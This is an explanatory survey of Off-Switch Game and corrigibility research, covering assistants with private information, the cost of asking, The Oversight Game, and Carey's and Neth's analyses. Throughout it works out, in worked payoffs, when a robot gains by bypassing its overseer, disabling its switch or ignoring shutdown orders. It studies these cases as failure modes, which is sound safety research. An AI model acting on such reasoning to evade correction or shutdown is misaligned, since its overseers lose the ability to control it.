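Modern code crashes version 1.0 of the system, for a payoff of −5, while legacy code on version 2.0 only fails to delete the files, for a payoff of −1. Suppose the assistant always asks the human before running its code. On version 1.0, running the code has an expected payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and shutdown has a payoff of 0, so she says no. On version 2.0, the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she says yes. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

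The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and deferring to the human only when it has modern code. Nothing changes on version 2.0, because she would have approved either kind. On version 1.0, they gain the 3 units that her refusal would have lost. The average payoff rises to 7/4, the highest that any pair of rules for the two players can achieve. An assistant that maximizes the shared payoff therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half of the time.

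Theorem 1 fails here because the human no longer knows U. She cannot see the code, and she refuses legacy code on version 1.0 because of what modern code would do there. The assistant can see that the code is legacy, so it knows her reason does not apply. If she could see the code too, she would approve exactly the two good combinations, always deferring to her would earn 2, and the assistant would have no reason to bypass her.

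Garber and colleagues generalise this with the idea of *redundant observations*. A player's observations are redundant if they add no information about the situation beyond what the other player has seen. Always deferring is among the best policies for the robot when its own observations are redundant, and never deferring is among the best when the human's are. In both cases the better-informed player can make the decision alone, even if neither knows everything. In the original Off-Switch Game the robot sees nothing that the human does not, so it can always defer.

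The robot defers more if the human learns everything it knows, but it may not defer more if her information improves by less than that. A second version of the example has three equally likely systems and two equally likely kinds of code.

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human can see only the first digit of the version number. The best policy is for the assistant to defer with both kinds of code, and for her to approve only on version 2.0. This earns 1 on average. If she can see the full number, the extra digit helps her when she knows the code is B, because B is worth running on version 1.1 but disastrous on version 1.0. The assistant can let her know the code is B only by deferring with code B and running code A without asking. This raises the average payoff to 4/3, compared with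 7/6 if the assistant still deferred every time.

By deferring or not, the assistant gives the human one bit of information about what it has seen, and the most useful bit can change when the human learns something new. Withholding information from the assistant can also backfire and make it defer less, as can better communication between the two. If the assistant can describe everything it has seen, always deferring is among the best policies again. But Garber and colleagues construct games in which a single additional message takes the assistant from always deferring to almost never doing so.

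Their examples prove that these reversals can happen but don't show how often they do in practice. The reversals don't depend entirely on signalling, because giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less even if she ignores the fact that it chose to ask.

Bypassing the human can be a problem even when it raises her payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out part of what a person cares about, so the policy with the highest payoff is not always the one she would want. A designer may then have good reason to accept a payoff of 1 instead of 7/4 to get an assistant that always asks.

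### Private information over many rounds

The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game lasts a single time-step, so shutdown destroys no future value V. Combining private information with further rounds can weaken deference in some versions of the game and make it unnecessary in others.

In the one-round version of the first file-deletion example, the assistant defers to the human on modern code because half of the time she prevents a crash. If shutdown is permanent and the assistant's later work is worth V, her refusal still avoids 5 units of harm but also loses V. If she judges only the code, deferring is better than running it by (5 − V)/2, which is 2.5 when V is 0 and negative when V exceeds 5. The assistant already bypassed her with legacy code because of what it knew. When V exceeds 5, it bypasses her with modern code too.

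Further rounds can also change who knows what. If her system stays the same and she approves modern code once, the assistant can infer that she has version 2.0. It then knows everything relevant that she knows and no longer needs to ask. If the results of earlier rounds instead taught her to recognise the code, she would gain the information advantage, and deferring would become more useful.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies learning of this second kind. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf, and its sensors can detect whether the shelf is giving way. The floor operator cannot see this and estimates a 30% chance that it is. The grasp is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, so by her estimate its expected value is +49. If she relies on that estimate alone, she allows the grasp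 even when the robot asks. The robot therefore gains nothing by asking, and it makes the grasp even when it knows the shelf is failing. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops it at once.

Over repeated rounds, the operator's false confidence can be corrected in two ways. She can learn from accidents, since 90% of grasps from a failing shelf have a result that a sound shelf never produces. Once her estimate of the hazard exceeds about 34%, she begins to stop the robot when it asks. Alternatively, the robot can ask whenever it detects a hazard, even though she will ignore the request in that round. If she takes the request into account afterwards, she can stop the robot from the next round on.

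Both routes depend on an assumption that removes the difficulty with V. In Tong's model, shutdown lasts only one round, so, as Tong notes, there is no "cost of shutdown". *The Oversight Game* has many steps but, as Tong describes it, no private information. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends the partially observable game to many steps but adds separate rewards for safe behaviour, so it does not show what the shared payoff would achieve alone.

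If shutdown were permanent in the warehouse, an effective warning would save 840 units but lose V, the value of the robot's later work. An operator who judged only the grasp would still press the switch. Ignoring any loss from asking, a robot whose later work was worth more than 840 units would do better to pull the item from the failing shelf without warning her.

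## When asking the human has a price

The games so far have not counted the time and thought the human spends answering. Freedman and Gleave proposed that the robot ask before every small action, and so in every round, as a remedy for a human who misjudges long plans. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that the human has to take time to listen to each proposal and think about it while the robot waits. She does this at most once in a one-round game, but a hundred times in a hundred-round game if the robot always asks.

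Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks its owner whether it should shut off every time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a soapy plate or touch a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything she didn't want, but it would need so much of her attention that it would be of little use. They expect the best robot to reject plans like this, which means it would sometimes take an action of uncertain value without asking.

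They are unsure whether such a robot is corrigible. Acting without asking resembles bypassing the human in the original game, but the robot still values her answers and shuts off when told to. The question is hard partly because, in the original game, a robot that doesn't ask also prevents the human from switching it off. A household robot can rinse a plate without asking and leave its switch working. It is then corrigible in the narrow sense, but its owner has to notice for herself when something is going wrong, and watching the robot also takes her time.

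### The price in a single round

If asking the human reduces the robot's payoff by c, the robot does best to defer only if Δ, its incentive to defer before c is subtracted, is greater than c. A robot that is certain what the human wants has a Δ of at most 0, so it does better not to defer whenever c is positive. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* proves this even for a rational human.

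An uncertain robot may still ask the human when asking has a price. For the bell-shaped belief centred on 1, Δ was about 0.76 with a standard deviation of 3 and 0.08 with a standard deviation of 1, so at a price of 0.2 the first robot still asks and the second does not. Human error can also make a robot better off not asking, even when asking is free. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that a robot facing a noisily rational human should defer only if |μ| is at most σ²/(2β), where μ and σ are the centre and spread of its belief and β is the noise. When β is 1, the limit is 4.5 for the first robot and 0.5 for the second. Since μ is 1 for both, only the first is within its limit.

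*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* concludes that a human who wants to preserve the switch should not penalise communication. This advice helps if the designer chooses the penalty. But if the penalty reflects the time she spends answering, leaving it out of the payoffs only makes the robot ask more often than she would like.

### One answer used many times

This example is not from any of the papers. An action, like watering the plants, is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Its value never changes. The owner is rational, can refuse the action without switching the robot off, and loses 0.2 each time she has to answer.

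In a single round, acting without asking is worth 0.8, and the owner's answer adds 0.1, as it did for the plants. That gain is smaller than the price of asking, so the robot does not ask.

If the same action comes up in n rounds, one answer at the start improves the choice in all of them and is worth 0.1n. The robot does best by asking once when n is greater than 2.

| Rounds | Never ask | Ask once, at the start | Ask every round |
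|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 8.8 | 7 |
| 100 | 80 | 89.8 | 70 |

A robot that asks every round does worse than one that never asks, no matter how long the game lasts, because it keeps giving up reward for an answer it already has.

The best time to ask is the first round, since each round of delay loses 0.1. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same pattern for an agent that must pay to see the reward for what it has just done. Its best strategy is to pay in some number of initial rounds and then stop for good. If it doesn't look in a given round, it knows no more than before and has fewer rounds left to use what it might learn. In one of their methods, the number of queries is proportional to the remaining episodes times the value of the information, divided by the price. In the example this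 ratio is 0.1n/0.2, which exceeds 1 when n exceeds 2.

Krueger and colleagues also warn against valuing queries one at a time, because a single observation rarely changes which action looks best. Suppose the owner in the example answers wrongly 10% of the time, independently each time. After one "no", the action is equally likely to be good or bad, so the robot has no reason to change its plan. A robot that considers only the next question therefore never asks. After two, the chance that the action is good falls to 0.1 and the robot should stop. If the robot asks again only after a "no", the answers add 0.072 a round to its payoff and asking subtracts 0.236 in total, on average, so the questions are worthwhile in a game of four rounds or more.

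The burden of a question may also vary over the run. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments in which the effect of an interruption depended on when it came. If a question reduces the owner's payoff by 0.5 now but only 0.1 in three rounds' time, waiting saves 0.4 and loses 0.3 through the delay, so the robot should wait. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents make a similar comparison, weighing the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. In four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules, by up to 1.36 points of utility when questions carried a high penalty.

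### When a refusal also switches the robot off

Longer games therefore give the robot a stronger reason to consult its owner early, but not to accept shutdown. Suppose the robot has other work worth 2 in each later round, and a short-sighted owner can refuse the action only by pressing a binding switch that ends the robot's run.

Over a hundred rounds, her answer still saves an expected 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. But one time in ten she presses the switch and loses 99 × 2 = 198 units of other work, an expected loss of 19.8. Asking also uses up 0.2 units, so on average it leaves her 10 units worse off than not asking. If she could refuse without pressing the switch, asking would leave her 9.8 units better off.

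Each extra round adds 0.1 to the value of her advice and 0.2 to the expected loss from shutdown. If the other work were worth only 0.5 a round, asking would be worthwhile in any game of more than three rounds, despite the risk of shutdown.

### Situations that never quite repeat

An agent can reuse one answer for a hundred rounds only if the same action keeps coming up. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that may never meet the same situation twice and can make mistakes it cannot undo. It starts with no knowledge, but at any step it can ask a mentor, who shows it what she would do. It asks when a situation is unfamiliar and otherwise relies on what it has learned from similar ones.

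Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the run gets longer, the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the share of steps at which it asks both approach 0. The number of questions can still grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of steps. The performance guarantee can also take a very long time to become useful. The bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows roughly as T raised to the power (2d + 1)/(2d + 2), where d is the number of dimensions in which situations can differ. Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many steps when d is 1, and about 4,096 times as many when d is 5.

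Asking about everything also makes each question less informative. In Tong's warehouse, a request is a warning only if the robot makes none when the shelf is sound. Tong proves that asking about sound shelves too lowers the payoff, whichever way the operator responds. If she allows the grasp, the warning has no effect and she has the burden of more questions. If she stops the robot, she also loses the good grasps.

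### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati model a game with many steps and a penalty for asking. At each step, an already trained agent proposes an action using a fixed rule. The agent then chooses whether to *play* (act alone) or *ask*, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee* it.

| Agent's choice | Human trusts | Human oversees |
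|---|---|---|
| Play | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Ask | The proposed action goes ahead | The human's review decides |

When the human reviews a proposal, she can approve it, replace it with another action or switch the agent off. The states of the game are those of the agent's task, plus an off state that it can never leave. If the agent plays, the human cannot intervene, even if she has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention is impossible or too expensive. Playing therefore means bypassing the human. Unlike the household robot, the agent cannot skip a question and still leave its switch within her reach.

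In the general model, the two players can have different payoffs, and later steps are discounted by a factor γ. In the version Overman and Bayati use most, both players lose the same large amount whenever an unsafe action goes ahead, and the same smaller amounts whenever the agent asks or the human oversees. Overman and Bayati prove that if some pair of policies avoids every unsafe action, there is a safe pair that keeps the expected loss from asking and oversight as low as safety allows. Neither player can reduce that loss by changing policy alone without giving up safety.

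### When more autonomy cannot harm the human

The main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing in one state while the human's policy stays the same. If the switch does not lower the agent's total payoff, it does not lower the human's either. So wherever the human would do strictly better if the agent asked, the agent would too.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the game must be a *Markov potential game*. This means that a single function Φ, the potential, measures both players' incentives. When one player changes policy and the other doesn't, that player's total payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each total can then be split into Φ and a remainder that depends only on the *other* player's policy:

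agent's total = Φ + K_A(human's policy)

human's total = Φ + K_H(agent's policy).

Second, K_H must not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. Overman and Bayati call this the *ask-burden assumption*. It rules out cases where the human gets so much separate benefit from being asked that the result no longer holds.

Suppose the agent gains 3 by switching policies. The human's policy has not changed, so K_A has not changed either, and Φ must have risen by 3. The human's total rises by the same 3 plus any change in K_H, which is at least 0. If the human valued being consulted for its own sake and K_H fell by 5, she would end up 2 worse off.

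When the agent and the human share the same payoffs, the result is immediate, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge, because their totals are equal. The theorem matters more when the payoffs differ. Their main example is a *strict-shutdown* version, where a review always switches the agent off permanently, for a payoff of 0. Asking lowers the human's payoff by c and doesn't affect the agent's. Let W_A and W_H be the value to the agent and to the human of letting the action go ahead, including all later steps. Overman and Bayati assume that W_H is at least W_A. If the human oversees with probability q, playing instead of asking adds q × W_A to the agent's payoff and q × W_H + c to the human's.

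W is the sum U + V from earlier. The robot that would overwater the plants, at a loss of 1, has later work worth 10, so W is 9 for both players. If the human oversees half the time and each question reduces her payoff by 0.2, the robot gains 4.5 by not asking and she gains 4.7. The theorem therefore allows an agent to avoid shutdown whenever its future is valuable. It guarantees that this also benefits the human if W_H is at least W_A, and a designer would have to be confident of that for every later step.

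Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result for payoffs that are only approximately shared. If each player's payoff differs from a common part by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the human's total by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). The guarantee becomes weaker as γ rises and later steps count more. With κ at 0.1, the maximum loss is 0.8 when γ is 0.5 and 40 when γ is 0.99.

### What the players learned

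In the first experiment, an agent crosses a grid of 10 by 12 squares. It learned its route before Overman and Bayati added lava, which blocks the route in three places. The simulated overseer can recognise a dangerous move but doesn't know the way to the goal, so a review replaces the move with a random safe one. The penalty is 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. During training, the rate of violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%.

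In a variant, asking reduced only the agent's reward, by 0.05, and overseeing reduced only the human's, by 0.5. The agent then asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw about 32%, still without a violation. With private penalties this large and γ at 0.99, the weaker guarantee allows the human to lose up to 200, four times the penalty for entering lava, so it does little to explain the good result.

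The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks, 30 of them held back for testing. In one task, a user asks an assistant to give access to her smart lock, starting at 8 p.m., to everyone she invited by email. The assistant could let in the wrong people at one step and, because she gave no end time, give guests permanent access at another. If it acts alone, it has an 80% chance of losing 40 at the first step and a 75% chance of losing 40 at the second. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 3, so the total penalty for a review is 6.

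If the assistant never asks, it completes the task for 30 but loses an expected 62, for a total of −32. With a review at every step, the total is about −18, because the reviews subtract more than the task adds. Overman and Bayati give a total of about +21 for reviews at only the two risky steps, but this seems to subtract too little for the reviews. At 6 per review, the total should be between 10.5 and 12.6, which is still well above the other two.

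Two separately trained copies of a language model played the agent and the human, and another language model had set the chances of harm. Over ten runs, the agent asked at about 99% of risky steps and 4% of safe ones, and the copy playing the human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. The experiment shows that two learners can find the steps where a review is worthwhile when the payoffs reward them for it.

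### Asking without being switched off

An agent that asks in the Oversight Game gives up control of its proposal, as a robot does when it defers in the Off-Switch Game. If the human oversees, the agent cannot reject the result. But her review does not always end the run. In the grid, it changed one move and the agent carried on. In the office and household tasks, it could halt the job, but a halt still earned between 3 and 9 units. Permanent shutdown in the Off-Switch Game earns 0 and also loses V, a loss the agents never faced while learning to ask.

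Overman and Bayati's bound on lost task performance depends on the same difference. If each correction reduces task performance by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 10 when ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. They note that if oversight shuts the agent down instead, the bound holds only where shutdown loses no more than ε. For a robot with 10 units of work left, ε would have to be about 10, and with the same γ the bound would allow a loss of 1,000.

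## A robot that learns as the rounds pass

In the one-round game, the robot decides with whatever uncertainty its designers gave it. In a longer game, it can reduce its uncertainty by watching what the human allows, refuses and does for herself. Because the incentive to defer comes from that uncertainty, a robot can begin by deferring and end with almost no reason to defer, even if the switch and the human don't change.

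### How fast the incentive runs out

The calculation below, which uses invented readings and comes from none of the papers, shows how quickly Δ shrinks as a bell-shaped belief narrows. For a belief with average μ (zero or more) and standard deviation σ, and a rational human,

Δ = σ φ(μ/σ) − μ Φ(−μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve below it.

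Suppose the robot faces the same action again and again, and its initial belief about U has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. It also gets readings of U, perhaps by watching how the owner does the job herself, and each reading is typically off by 2 units. The standard deviation falls to 1 after three readings and to 0.5 after fifteen in total. The readings in the table average 1, so the average of the belief stays at 1. The last column gives the future value V above which the robot does better to bypass the human, assuming that the switch is binding and she is short-sighted.

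| Readings | Standard deviation | Δ in one round | Chance that she presses | V above which bypassing is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.40 | 31% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.083 | 16% | 0.53 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 2.3% | 0.19 |

V can stay large even when Δ falls almost to zero. If the action comes up in ten later rounds, and a refusal in those rounds only cancels the action, each round is worth 1 + Δ. V then falls from about 14 to about 10 and levels off. Any other work the robot has to do keeps its full value.

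A robot with a V of 0.5 therefore defers at first, still defers after three readings, and bypasses the human after fifteen. With a V of 10, it bypasses her from the start. Deferring is then worse than bypassing by 2.69 before the readings but by only 0.22 after fifteen, because by then the robot rarely expects her to press the off switch.

Readings will usually move the robot's average for U, and if that average moves towards 0, Δ can rise. But averaged over everything the readings might show, Δ must fall by exactly as much as the robot gains from them. At the start, knowing whether U is positive or negative is worth 0.396 more than acting on the average. Three readings give the robot 0.303 of this and leave 0.093 for the human's answer to add. Fifteen readings leave 0.022.

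### Obedience to repeated orders

The original Off-Switch Game does not specify how the robot became uncertain. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) let the robot learn from the human's orders and studied how this affected its obedience.

At every step, the human orders one of the robot's possible actions, and the robot carries out either that action or another. The human and the robot receive the same reward, which is a weighted sum of the action's features. For a household robot, the features might be noise, speed and mess. Only the human, who is noisily rational, knows the weights. Each step has a new set of actions that does not depend on earlier choices, and no order ends the run. The robot never loses later rounds by obeying, so V plays no part in the results.

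Milli and colleagues define a robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows the human's latest order. Its *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward it earns on average than it would by following the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of 0, so any robot with a positive advantage must sometimes disobey.

They compare a blindly obedient robot with three that use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring what someone wants from her behavior. Each of the three estimates the weights from the orders so far and picks the action that is best under its estimate.

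- The optimal robot averages over all possible weights, according to how probable they are given its prior belief and the orders.
- The maximum-a-posteriori robot uses the single most probable set of weights.
- The maximum-likelihood robot ignores the prior and uses the weights that best explain the orders.

An invented case with two actions shows why obedience falls. One action is always worth +1 and the other −1. The robot does not know at first which is which, and the human orders the better one 90% of the time. The robot obeys the first order. If the second order agrees with the first and the third does not, the robot disobeys the third, because two orders outweigh one. This happens 9% of the time, and disobeying is right in 90% of those cases. At the third step, the robot's obedience is therefore 91% and its autonomy advantage is 0.144. Eventually it learns which action is better. It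 then obeys only the 90% of orders that are correct, and its advantage is 0.2.

Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal robot's advantage is never negative, and that it obeys every order only if the human is rational. Any of these robots whose estimate settles on the true weights eventually obeys the human only when her order is the best one. In simulations with ten actions, ten features and a β of 2, the maximum-likelihood robot's advantage rose towards its maximum over time and its obedience fell. With a less rational human, the robot could gain more in the long run, but it took longer to do so because her orders were poorer evidence of the true weights.

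The maximum-likelihood robot is the most obedient at the start. It follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best, while the other two robots may not follow it. It also chooses the same actions whatever level of noise its designers attribute to the human, because a wrong level only scales all the estimated weights up or down together.

None of the three can follow an order to take an action that no set of weights would make best. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions whose features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any weights that make the third action worse than the second also make the first better than the second, so the second action never beats both of the others. If that action is switching off, the robot will never switch off when told to, however often the human repeats the order, because its model of what people can want doesn't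 include a preference for switching it off.

The list of features can be wrong in less obvious ways. When Milli and colleagues gave the maximum-likelihood robot superfluous features, it was more obedient than with the correct list, and its advantage still reached the maximum. When they left features out, it was less obedient than it should have been and its advantage could turn negative, so the human would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. For example, if an owner orders a slow way of cleaning because it is quiet, a robot with no feature for noise can only explain her order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of too many features.

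They also propose a test in which the robot obeys every order during an initial *burn-in* period and checks, for each order, whether it would have obeyed if it had heard no others. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always pass. If the robot often fails, it treats its model as wrong and obeys from then on. With a burn-in of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary version when features were missing and equally well when none were.

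### Disabling the switch first and learning afterwards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a robot with an outside source of information about U might disable its switch, learn, and only then decide. The readings of U are that kind of source. Suppose the robot can block a binding switch, take three readings, and then act or idle. If its initial belief about U is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 2, this plan is worth 1.303 + V. Deferring to a short-sighted human at the start is worth 1.396 + 0.69V, because she lets the robot continue 69% of the time.

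With three readings and V at 0, the robot does better by 0.093 if it defers, because the human's answer is more accurate than the readings. Disabling the switch becomes better once V exceeds 0.30. That threshold is 1.28 for a robot with no readings and 0.07 for one with fifteen. A robot that is better at learning what people want can therefore have a stronger reason to disable its switch.

### Fully updated deference

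Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI drew a more general conclusion, which he called the *problem of fully updated deference*. Once a robot has learned everything it expects to learn, it has no informational reason to defer, because the human's reaction can no longer improve its choice. A robot that foresees this point also has a reason to stay switched on until then.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that has three equally likely theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips are wrong but still has to choose between the other two.

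The payoffs in the next table are invented. The right product is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. Shutdown is worth 60 instead of 0, because people still get some of what they want on their own. Finding out which theory is correct reduces the payoff by 5.

| The AI's choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Pick one of the two remaining products | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 |
| Let the programmer switch it off | 60 |
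| Stay on, find out, then make the right one | 95 |

Without the last row, the AI does best to accept shutdown. The case for shutdown would be even stronger with more theories left, because a guess among a hundred is worth only 1. Astral Codex Ten attributes this argument to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley. The last row is MIRI's answer. An AI that can keep learning has a better option than shutdown, and it can choose that option even while it is still very uncertain.

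The AI has a reason to resist the switch because it expects to gain 35 units from its later work, the difference between 60 and 95. Certainty alone would leave it indifferent, like the certain robot in the one-round game with a rational human.

Russell replied that the outcome is bad only if the AI starts out assigning zero probability to what people really want. He also saw little harm in a small error. If the AI's final goal gives people 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they are probably still far better off than on their own. In the example, they would get nearly 95 instead of 60, so a programmer who switched off the AI would be making a mistake.

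Having many rounds helps Russell's case in one respect, because a long future gives an AI reason to learn carefully and little reason to rush to a conclusion. If a thousand equally valuable rounds remain, using one more to study gives up a thousandth of their total value, so it is worthwhile if it improves the other rounds by slightly more than 0.1%.

Yudkowsky accepted that an AI with a perfect rule for learning human values would serve people well. But it would still not let them switch it off, or let its programmers add a line of code they had left out. He also doubted that anyone can state a rule close enough to perfect. He expected that, once more evidence was not worth gathering, the AI's average estimate of what people value would be so wrong that acting on it would destroy everything they care about.

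Russell also pointed out that "do nothing, keep observing" is an action the AI can propose. If people might object, for instance because the AI is blocking the train tracks, it has a reason to ask first. If observing is certain to be harmless, he saw no problem. This answers the objection only if people are worried about the observing. They may want the AI off today because of what it will do once it has finished learning. An AI that expects to learn correctly doesn't expect those later actions to harm them.

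For Astral Codex Ten, the deciding question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct. The AI cannot settle this by its own calculation, because it compares the same two numbers, 95 and 60, whether its final goal is almost right or is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour.

### When the robot learns the wrong thing

Further rounds correct a mistaken belief only if the robot gave the truth some probability at the start. Suppose clearing the desk does the owner 3 units of harm, and she objects each time the robot begins, but it can ignore her. The robot considers only two explanations, which it initially thinks equally likely. Either clearing is worth +4 and she objects by mistake 10% of the time, or it is worth +1 and she objects by mistake 30% of the time. After ten objections, the second explanation is about 59,000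 times as probable as the first. The robot is now almost certain that clearing is worth +1 and that she objects by mistake 30% of the time, so it keeps clearing the desk.

Suppose the robot also gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to a third explanation, that clearing the desk is harmful and the owner objects to it 90% of the time. It does best to stop at the fifth objection, after clearing the desk four times and doing 12 units of harm. Here a very small initial probability is enough to protect the owner from further harm, which supports Russell's emphasis on a broad prior.

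Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes errors that a broad prior over the human's preferences would not fix. He starts from the model of Milli and colleagues and adds the possibility that programmers gave the robot a faulty reward function. In his main scenario, a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. Nine times out of ten, the robot has the correct formula. Otherwise a sign error turns it into 2 + 52θ, and the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54.

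The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because even the lower value its formula gives that action is greater than 1. Learning does not help, because the more certain the robot becomes that θ is 1, the more highly it values the disastrous action.

The robot is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of cases, which contribute 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the human's expected payoff. The other cases can add at most 1.45, so she loses on average whatever orders she gives.

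Carey then adds an off state worth 0, which the human can order the robot to enter after it has started on the risky course. The faulty robot ignores the order. It expects at least 2 from continuing, so no value of θ would give a rational human a reason to want it off. It assumes she errs less than 1% of the time, and it treats her order as one of those errors.

If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can protect herself by recommending the safe action and ordering shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot has another route to the risky action that bypasses the point where she can shut it down, the faulty robot takes it to avoid even a small chance of a shutdown order, and the human again faces the loss of 2.5.

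Carey also found that rewarding the robot for shutting down was as fragile as the balanced shutdown button. If the reward matches what the robot would have gained by continuing, the robot avoids the button when it can use the button's parts for a slight gain, and leaves the button alone when avoiding it would mean a slight loss.

The burn-in test can miss such errors as well. Carey imagines a robot whose software records a good action and a bad one under the same name. While the human keeps ordering the good action, the robot predicts every order and passes the test. Once the burn-in ends, it performs the bad action in every round. If the good action was shutting down, the robot can permanently ignore the human's orders.

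Carey's error probabilities and payoffs are only illustrative and don't estimate how often real systems would fail. But they show why it isn't enough for a robot to be harmless if it has learned correctly. A shutdown button is for cases where something else has gone wrong, so the robot's reason to respect it should not depend on its whole belief and reward function being right. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for programmers to verify. The robot should have no incentive to remove this module and a small incentive to keep it.

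### A robot that does not want the answer, or does not trust it

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, raises two doubts that apply even without a programming error. The robot may not value learning, and if it does, it may not expect to learn what the human actually prefers.

The theorem that free information never has negative expected value applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. Neth doubts that every AI will meet these conditions. Designers might want a robot that gives extra weight to the worst case, or one that uses a range of probabilities when it has little evidence. Both kinds can prefer to avoid free information. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a sophisticated robot should allow that it might update wrongly.

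The example of the papers on the desk shows roughly how much a robot must doubt itself before it should refuse to listen to its owner. Suppose the owner's answer is reliable, but the robot makes the final decision and has a probability δ of drawing the opposite conclusion from that answer. If the papers are 60% likely to be rubbish, listening is worth 2.4 − 3.6δ and clearing them at once is worth 1.2, so the robot should refuse to listen only if δ is above one third. If the robot thinks they are 90% likely to be rubbish, the threshold falls to about 8%.

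Neth's second doubt is that the human's answer may mislead the robot. Suppose an assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, and its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always matches her preference, and 40.5 − 41ε if it misleads Rob with probability ε. Rob therefore does better not to ask once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

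The arithmetic is the same as for a human who makes mistakes, but improving Alice's judgement might not help, because Rob may mishear her. She may also be lying, deceiving herself, or misreporting her preferences for strategic reasons.

The example also shows that learning Alice's answer is different from deferring to it. At an ε of 2%, deferring is worth 39.68, while hearing her answer and remaining free to ignore it is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Rob can therefore satisfy every condition of the theorem about free information, listen to Alice, and still book the hotel after she says no.

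Neth grants that Rob's choice is reasonable if its prior belief is reasonable. But the Off-Switch Game was attractive because it seemed to give a robot a reason to defer even when its designers could not specify a reward function correctly. If misleading answers are possible, deference depends on the robot's prior belief about human preferences, which is presumably as hard to specify as a reward function. Even if such a robot would still defer most of the time, Neth worries that one exception could do permanent damage. In an example he borrows from Russell, an AI goes ahead with a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky orange forever.

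### Which objections need a second round

Carey's sign error causes harm in a single round, and later rounds only give the faulty robot more chances to repeat it. Suppose the robot plays the original game, with a binding switch and only the risky action. It believes the action is worth 2 or 54, so if it thinks the human is rational, it expects bypassing her and deferring to her to be worth the same. If it expects her to answer wrongly 0.5% of the time, deferring loses 0.005 × 28 = 0.14 by its own calculation, so it bypasses her.

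Misleading answers can also make the robot stop deferring in one round, as in the hotel example, but fewer of them are enough as the robot learns. With the bell-shaped belief centred on 1, the robot stops deferring when the human's answers mislead it more than 22% of the time. After three readings the limit is 7%, and after fifteen it is 0.4%, so the robot can stop deferring even if her answers are as reliable as before.

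A robot's distrust of its own learning gives it no reason to avoid the switch in the original game. A rational human's answer takes effect automatically, so the robot does not have to interpret it. Whatever U turns out to be, deferring is then at least as good as bypassing her or switching itself off, and a robot that worries about worst cases or uses a range of probabilities can accept this comparison too. Neth notes that aversion to information becomes a problem when the robot itself has to act on the answer. This also happens in a longer game if the robot uses today's answer to decide what to do tomorrow. However, more rounds do not change the limits of one third and 8%, because they multiply the gains and losses from listening equally.

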